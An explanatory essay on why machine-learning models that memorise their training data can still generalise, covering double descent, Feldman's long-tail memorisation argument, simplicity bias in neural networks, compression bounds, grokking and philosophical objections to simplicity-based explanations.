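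A memorised error does more harm the more new cases it decides. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a stored number decides the label of every new number up to halfway to its neighbours. If 10% of the stored labels are wrong, the rule therefore copies a wrong label to about 10% of new cases, which is why its error approaches 18% as the sample grows, when 10% is achievable. The error approaches the lowest achievable if the rule instead takes a majority vote among the k nearest cases, where k grows with the sample but becomes an ever smaller share of it. The rule then no longer fits the sample perfectly.

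The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives an example from language models. When researchers reword a well-known brainteaser to make it much easier, the models often give the answer to the original. The essay suggests that such mistakes may be confined to problems that sound like the memorised one.

### Double descent

The degree-4 polynomial that overfitted five measurements had five parameters, one for each measurement, so it was the only polynomial of its degree that fitted them exactly. Infinitely many polynomials of degree 20 fit the same measurements exactly, so a learner can choose one that predicts better.

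Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured the error on new data on either side of this point, which they call the *interpolation threshold*. In one experiment, each hypothesis was a weighted sum of randomly generated wave-like functions of an image's pixels. They fitted these sums to 10,000 handwritten digits, gradually increasing the number of functions. The error on new digits first fell and then rose, as in the classical account of overfitting. At 10,000 functions the fit became exact, and the hypothesis was useless for telling digits apart. With still more functions the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern *double descent*.

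Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a small neural network trained on 4,000 images of digits. The network had ten outputs, one for each digit, so the threshold came at about 40,000 weights (4,000 × 10), or roughly 50 units in the middle layer. By the same calculation, a network would need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet exactly, more than many networks had at the time. They therefore thought the classical curve was the better guide for data sets of that size.

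Past the threshold, the fitting method selects one of many perfect fits. In the experiment with wave-like functions, it selected the one with the smallest weights. A larger class contains more perfect fits, so the smallest weights can be smaller. With ten data points on a line, for example, the overall size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 functions to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to this preference for smoothness.

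Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that for methods other than deep learning, the double descent curve joins the results of two different experiments. One of Belkin's examples used decision trees. A tree can grow only until each of its end points, or leaves, holds a single observation, so Belkin and colleagues then added parameters by averaging the answers of more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the size and the number of trees separately. The error followed a classical curve when only the size increased, and simply fell when only the number increased. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier or later from growing trees to adding them.

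The sums of wave-like functions are a less obvious case, because only the number of functions seems to grow. Curth and colleagues prove that once there are more functions than observations, choosing the smallest weights is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step combines all the functions into as many new ones as there are observations, without using the labels. The second fits one weight to each new function. Adding functions therefore improves the new functions without increasing the number of weights fitted to the labels. When Curth and colleagues replaced the number of parameters with a measure of how many a method effectively uses on new cases, the double descent turned back into a classical curve.

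The objection is convincing for these methods, and it weakens the claim that complexity beyond the threshold improves prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that it does not cover deep learning. It also does not justify the textbook rule that a perfect fit is a sign of bad predictions, since Curth and colleagues accept that methods past the threshold can predict unseen cases well. The gain is limited to unseen cases because every perfect fit gives the same answers on the inputs already in the sample.

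### When rare cases have to be memorised

So far memorising has been at best harmless, but Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it is sometimes necessary for the best possible predictions.

The argument uses a precise definition. The degree to which a method memorises the label of an observation is

P(the method gets that observation right after learning from the whole sample) − P(the method gets it right after learning from the sample without that observation).

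A lookup table with the default "no" has a memorisation score of 1 on each observed "yes" string, because it would get that string wrong if it had not stored it. It scores 0 on each observed "no" string, because it would get that string right anyway. Feldman shows that, in expectation, the average score equals the gap between true error and sample error. For the table in the original 20-bit example, the average score and the gap are both about 25%.

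Suppose that the cases fall into many groups, some common and some rare, and that a learner cannot work out a group's label without seeing at least one member. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species in many settings, and a penguin looks unlike most other birds. In a sample of n observations, some groups will appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorising its single label will probably improve predictions for the whole group. If the group is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing.

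The learner cannot determine which kind of group a single observation comes from. Ignoring all the single observations would lose the useful ones, so the best strategy is to memorise them all, including the worthless ones. The learner should also memorise a single observation that may be mislabelled, as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. If a mislabelled observation belongs to a common group, the learner can infer the correct label from the other members, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

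How much this matters depends on how many groups have a frequency of around 1/n. Image and text data often have a *long tail* of rare groups that together account for a substantial share of the cases. Feldman calculates an example with 50,000 groups, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the observations are the only ones from their group. With ten equally common labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single observations has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

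A memorised label is useful only if it influences the answers for similar cases. It does so in the nearest-neighbour rule, but not in the conjunction with a list of exceptions, where each exception covers only one string. For the nearest-neighbour rule, this means that memorised errors harm predictions for similar cases, while memorised rare cases improve them. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the sample is noise and how much is rare but correct.

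As evidence, Feldman cites networks trained under *differential privacy*, which prevents memorising by limiting how much any single observation can affect the result. On handwritten digits, these networks were 98% accurate, compared with 99.2% for the same networks trained without the restriction. On photographed house numbers, which are harder, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. The theory predicts this pattern, but the methods that ensure privacy also add random noise, which could account for part of the lost accuracy.

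*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare features can also help a learner when they appear in combination. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a separate proof, based on information theory, that a learner needs to memorise single observations to come close to the lowest achievable error. It also warns that memorising may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how closely the settings of these proofs resemble typical data sets. The proofs assume that a learner cannot work out the labels of rare groups from the common ones. If a short rule also covers the rare cases, as the conjunction does for every 20-bit string, a learner that finds the rule does not need to memorise them.

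## Whether neural networks favour simple hypotheses, and what that explains

A large neural network can represent a short rule that covers every case, a table that memorises the sample, and an enormous number of hypotheses in between. Many researchers propose that such networks still predict well because training is far more likely to arrive at a simple hypothesis that fits the sample than at a complex one. The capacity of the hypothesis class would then matter little, because training would seldom end at its complex hypotheses. There is now fairly good evidence that some networks have this bias, but researchers dispute whether it explains their success.

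### Random networks on seven-bit strings

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a domain small enough to analyse in detail, the 128 strings of seven bits. A hypothesis labels each string 0 or 1, so there are about 3 × 10^38 hypotheses. Their network, with ten layers of 40 units, can represent all of them. They set its weights at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded the resulting hypothesis each time. The frequencies give the network's prior.

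Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the researchers used a substitute based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a method used in common compressed file formats. It goes through the 128 labels in order and scores the list by how many new patterns appear. A list that alternates "yes" and "no" scores low, and a list of coin tosses scores high. With ordinary settings, the probability that a given hypothesis of complexity K came up was roughly proportional to 2^(−K).

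Earlier studies had found a similar bias but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias in networks whose units apply the S-shaped function tanh, by setting the standard deviation of the initial weights at values from 1 to 8. When the initial weights are more widely spread, such a network enters a chaotic regime, and its bias towards simple hypotheses weakens.

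They then trained networks on 64 of the strings until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10^19 hypotheses fit such a sample. When the true rule was simple, networks with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a standard deviation of 8. When the rule was very complex, both did poorly. A learner that picked a consistent hypothesis at random did no better than chance on any rule. The strongly biased networks usually found a hypothesis simpler than the true rule, and the weakly biased ones usually found a more complex one.

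A modest change in the bias matters this much because complex hypotheses are so numerous. Suppose the network produces each hypothesis of complexity K with a probability proportional to 2^(−aK). There are about 2^K such hypotheses, so their total probability is proportional to 2^((1 − a)K). If a is 1, this total is the same for every K, and the network is as likely to produce a hypothesis of complexity 20 as one of complexity 100. If a is 0.8, any particular hypothesis of complexity 20 is still 2^64 times as likely as any particular one of complexity 100, but the hypotheses of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

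The two kinds of network resembled these two cases. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest hypotheses were each about 10^25 times as likely as the average hypothesis, but the complex hypotheses together still held most of the probability because there were so many more of them.

In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every hypothesis above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit beyond the complexity of the true rule, the learner that picked at random made steadily more errors, much as expected from the counting bound. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed, because it rarely reached complex hypotheses even when they were allowed. This is good evidence that a bias towards simple hypotheses can replace restricting the learner to a small class of them.

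The results on images are less direct. On small samples of handwritten digits and colour photographs, a wider spread of initial weights again led to more errors. When the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the digits' labels, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. But the researchers measured complexity by estimating how densely the boundaries between labels are packed, which is closer to smoothness than to length of description. A chaotic network also magnifies small differences between inputs, so it is less likely to give similar cases the same label. Widening the spread may therefore have weakened both a bias towards simplicity and a bias towards smoothness, and the experiments don't show which of them mattered.

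### A flexible class with a soft preference

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that this behaviour needs no new theory. It recommends a *soft inductive bias*, which keeps the hypothesis class as flexible as possible but ranks the hypotheses that fit equally well. The traditional remedy for overfitting is to restrict the class instead.

Polynomials provide the simplest example. If w_j is the coefficient of x^j, each coefficient adds a penalty of γ^j × w_j², with γ greater than 1. When γ is 2, a coefficient of a given size is penalised 512 times as much on x^10 as on x. Data that lie on a straight line then produce a nearly straight fit, but the polynomial can still use the higher terms if they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's simulations, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty predicted at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised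 polynomial of degree 15, on three problems and at every sample size. A penalised polynomial of degree 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise, the combination that had seemed puzzling in neural networks.

Wilson supports the argument with a bound like Langford's, extended to hypotheses that make mistakes on the sample. Choose a prior P before seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

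true error of h ≤ sample error of h + sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

If a compressed file of C bits can store h, a suitable prior makes ln(1/P(h)) at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, regardless of how many hypotheses the class contains. One can train a network by any method, compress it, and put the file size into the formula. The next table gives the results for the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.05.

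| Stored hypothesis | Bits | Amount added to the sample error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million weights at 32 bits each, uncompressed | 51,200,000 | about 1,900% |
| Any network that reproduces random labels | at least about 166,000 | at least 107% |
| A network compressed to 10,000 bits | 10,000 | 26% |
| A network compressed to 1,900 bits | 1,900 | 11.6% |

Random labels for 50,000 photographs in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them all almost certainly can't be compressed much below that size. The compression bound is then useless, as it should be, but it can be informative for a network trained on the true labels. A bound based on VC dimension can't distinguish between these two cases.

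Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues put an upper bound of 16.6% on the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10, and that the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. They used *PAC-Bayes* bounds, a related family that can require fewer bits because it covers a whole distribution of good hypotheses. To get 16.6% from the formula above, a network that mislabelled 5% of the sample would have to be described in about 1,900 bits.

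It is less clear why trained networks compress so well. Wilson suggests that compressible hypotheses occupy more of the space of possible weights, and that their share grows with the size of the network. As evidence, Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit the sample, and got predictions competitive with those of ordinary training. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the weight settings computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute, though they caution that a narrow network is not quite the same as a short program.

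### What it costs a network to memorise

A table of observations grows with the sample, but a general rule does not. Researchers have looked for this difference inside networks by studying *grokking*, in which a network fits its sample early in training but predicts new cases well only much later. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation based on weight decay, the penalty on large weights. They compared how efficiently the network's internal circuits produce the right answers under that penalty.

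The standard test is arithmetic with remainders. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks to divide whole numbers modulo a prime p, which gives p(p − 1) possible questions. By their formula, memorising the answers takes about log2(p + 2) bits per question. For p = 113, memorising the answers to a quarter of the questions takes about 21,700 bits, half takes 43,300, and three quarters takes 65,000. The rule "multiply the first number by the inverse of the second" is the same for every sample size.

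Song and Ye found that their networks could store about 0.785 bits of random information per weight. Memorising half the questions for p = 113 should therefore take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that answered nearly all questions correctly, including the unseen half, had slightly fewer. These networks must have stored something more compact than a table, though perhaps only slightly. Song and Ye did not measure the size of the rule itself.

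One might expect grokking to begin once a network is large enough to memorise its sample. It doesn't. Networks with plenty of room to memorise still learned the rule without any delay. Song and Ye attribute this to a race between memorising and generalising. They timed memorisation separately, on random answers, and found that it took about

12.07 × exp(11.1 × f) passes through the sample,

where f is the share of the network's capacity that the sample would fill. A network with twice the necessary capacity takes about 3,100 passes, and one with ten times the capacity takes about 37. The time needed to learn the rule fell less steeply as networks grew. Grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal, although the match was not exact. Extrapolating the two trends, Song and Ye predicted that no network of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, and found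 none that did at 197 and 199.

These results complicate the claim that training picks the simplest hypothesis that fits. A large network memorises the answers first, because that is quicker, and only later learns the rule. If researchers stopped training as soon as the network fitted the observations perfectly, they would find that it had only memorised the answers.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much text-generating networks can store. They trained the networks on random sequences, which a network can only memorise, and counted how many bits shorter the sequences became when encoded with the network's help. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Song and Ye's much lower figure, for different networks on a different task,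 suggests that no single number of bits per weight applies to all networks and tasks.

To measure how much real text a network had memorised, Morris and colleagues subtracted whatever a larger reference network could also predict, so that a correct answer to a sum would not count as memorised. As the amount of training text grew, networks memorised more until they reached capacity. With still more text, they stored less about particular passages and learned more reusable patterns.

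At 3.6 bits per weight, a language model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much, so it can't be a lookup table for its training text. But a network without room for a table has to find regularities to predict well, so we can learn little from this about networks that could have memorised everything and did not.

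### Small weights and short programs

Weight decay would connect these findings to Occam's razor if small weights meant a short description. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves such a connection for one kind of network. Suppose all weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Raise the size of each weight to some fixed power p of at least 1, add up the results, and divide by δ^p. If every non-zero weight is as small as possible, this total is simply the number of non-zero weights. For a function f of Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest total of any network that computes f approaches

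K / log2 K

as K grows, in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with N non-zero weights can be described by listing their positions, at about log2 N bits each, so a network with few non-zero weights has a short program. To store a program in a network, one chooses which weights in a large grid of mostly zeros are non-zero. Each non-zero weight then carries many bits through its position alone.

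The theorem holds only if the network is *looped*, meaning that it applies the same layers repeatedly, and has unlimited memory, so that it can run any program. The weights must also have fixed precision. The result describes the limit of long programs, and convergence can be slow. For a program of a million bits, the limiting formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the grid in Musat's proof needs about 375,000. The theorem also concerns the network with the smallest weights, which training may never find.

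Musat also looked for a version of Mingard and colleagues' result about random weights, but the partial findings were negative. As looped networks with independently drawn weights get larger, either almost none of them have small weights or almost none ever produce an output. A penalty on weights can therefore favour short programs even where random weights do not.

### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training may be biased towards smooth hypotheses, small weights or short descriptions. They object to the conclusion that this bias explains good prediction. The accounts they examine identify a bias and describe it as a preference for simplicity, but do not justify the assumption that this preference is good.

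The older guarantees concern the capacity of a class of hypotheses. Smoothness, small weights and short descriptions are properties of individual hypotheses, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for them. Whether a hypothesis has these properties also depends on the choice of language or parameters, so that choice is part of what one assumes. In their view, people now appeal to "simplicity" in place of the missing theorem, which makes a substantial assumption about the data look like the application of a familiar principle.

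The objection is easier to see without the word "simple". Suppose someone explained a network's success with photographs of frogs by saying that it picks hypotheses with small weights. We would naturally ask why hypotheses with small weights should be right about frogs. Even Ebtekar and colleagues, who favour an explanation based on short programs, concede that a soft preference among hypotheses isn't guaranteed to prevent overfitting unless it suits the problem.

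Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap:

- **The world is simple.** The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning might be evidence for a simple world, but that here the success is what needs explaining.
- **People make the data simple.** Researchers decide what to record, how to classify it and which records to put together, and simple patterns may enter the data this way without anyone intending it. This is less plausible for text from the internet, which people mostly gather as they find it.
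- **The assumption holds only locally.** The philosophers Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that networks succeed with photographs because natural images have particular statistical correlations, which networks are well suited to exploit. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but not for learning from tables of data.

The local answer seems the most promising, because we can test it on one kind of data at a time, but it also gives up the most. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it something of a retreat, since it replaces a general principle with a separate investigation for each subject, and the bias that matters may turn out not to be towards simplicity.

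### What compression bounds can answer

A defender of Wilson's account can cite the compression bound as a theorem about individual hypotheses, since it gives each one its own limit. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound is tight only if the hypotheses that fit are compressible under the chosen prior. The connection to prediction therefore still depends on an assumption about the problem, and Lotfi and colleagues supplied one by appealing to the structure in real data.

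But the bound can be used without making that assumption. The guarantee holds whatever the reason the compressed file is small, and if the data have no structure, the file will be large and the user can see that the bound is useless. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe Wilson's theorem as essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on description length, and Sterkenburg's own defence of structural risk minimisation relies on guarantees of this kind.

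This seems a good reply for any particular network that compresses well. It doesn't explain why training on photographs should produce such networks, and any other prior fixed in advance would give an equally valid bound. It also doesn't cover hypotheses that memorise errors. In the 20-bit example with a tenth of the labels wrong, the conjunction mislabels about 10% of 1,000 observations, and Wilson's formula gives an upper bound of about 21% on its true error. Adding a list of the 100 or so wrong labels makes the hypothesis consistent with the observations and barely changes its predictions, but the list takes about 1,500 bits. Even Langford's tighter bound for consistent hypotheses is then about 105%, and it is still about 80% with 10,000 observations. The bounds can explain why the compressible part of a hypothesis predicts well, but not why memorising the errors does so little harm.

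Experiments could help show whether neural networks favour rules with short descriptions or smooth rules, whose labels rarely change when a single bit does. The rule "yes when an odd number of bits are on" has a very short program, but its label changes whenever any single bit does. Other rules are smooth but take many bits to describe. Researchers could train the same networks on both kinds, with equal numbers of samples. If the networks did well only on the smooth rules, it would be wrong to call their bias "simplicity" in the sense of short programs. To test the local explanation, researchers could alter the correlations in a set of photographs without changing the labels, and see whether the networks lose their advantage over other methods.

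Experiments of this kind could identify the bias and the data it suits. Closing the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe would also take a theorem showing that if the source has a certain property, which people can check without training a network, then hypotheses with small weights or short descriptions have a low true error.
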